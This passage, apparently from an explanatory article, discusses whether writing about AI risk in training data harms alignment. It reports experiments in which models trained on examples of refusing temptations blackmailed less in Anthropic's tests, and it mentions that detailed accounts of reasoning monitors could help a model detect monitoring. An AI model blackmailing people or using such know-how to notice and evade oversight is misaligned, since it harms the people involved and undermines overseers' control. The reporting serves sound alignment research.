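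So the experiments give people little reason to stop warning about AI. Many of the helpful documents described an AI that considered a harmful action and rejected it, which requires describing the harm. Adding those documents worked about as well whether the web's gloomy text was left in or filtered out. Good examples were also about as effective when they appeared only in the last 1% of pretraining, with a rate of about 15% after the further training, compared with 13% when they ran throughout. Performance on tests of general ability fell by two to four percentage points.

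One writer's silence would also change very little. Amodei's 20,000-word essay on the risks is roughly 27,000 tokens, or about one part in 20 million of the text these small models were trained on. Copies and commentary would raise that share, but if a developer added good examples equal to 1% of the training text, they would be about 200,000 times as long as the essay.

The examples work better when they include reasons. Anthropic first trained Claude on examples of refusing temptations much like those in its tests, and misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included discussion of the ethics of the choice, it fell to 3%. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the test, although Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on similar scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much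 more often than later models.

The case for filtering out a few kinds of technical detail is stronger. Tice and colleagues give the example of detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help a model detect when it is being monitored. Developers can leave these discussions out of the training data while researchers continue to publish them.
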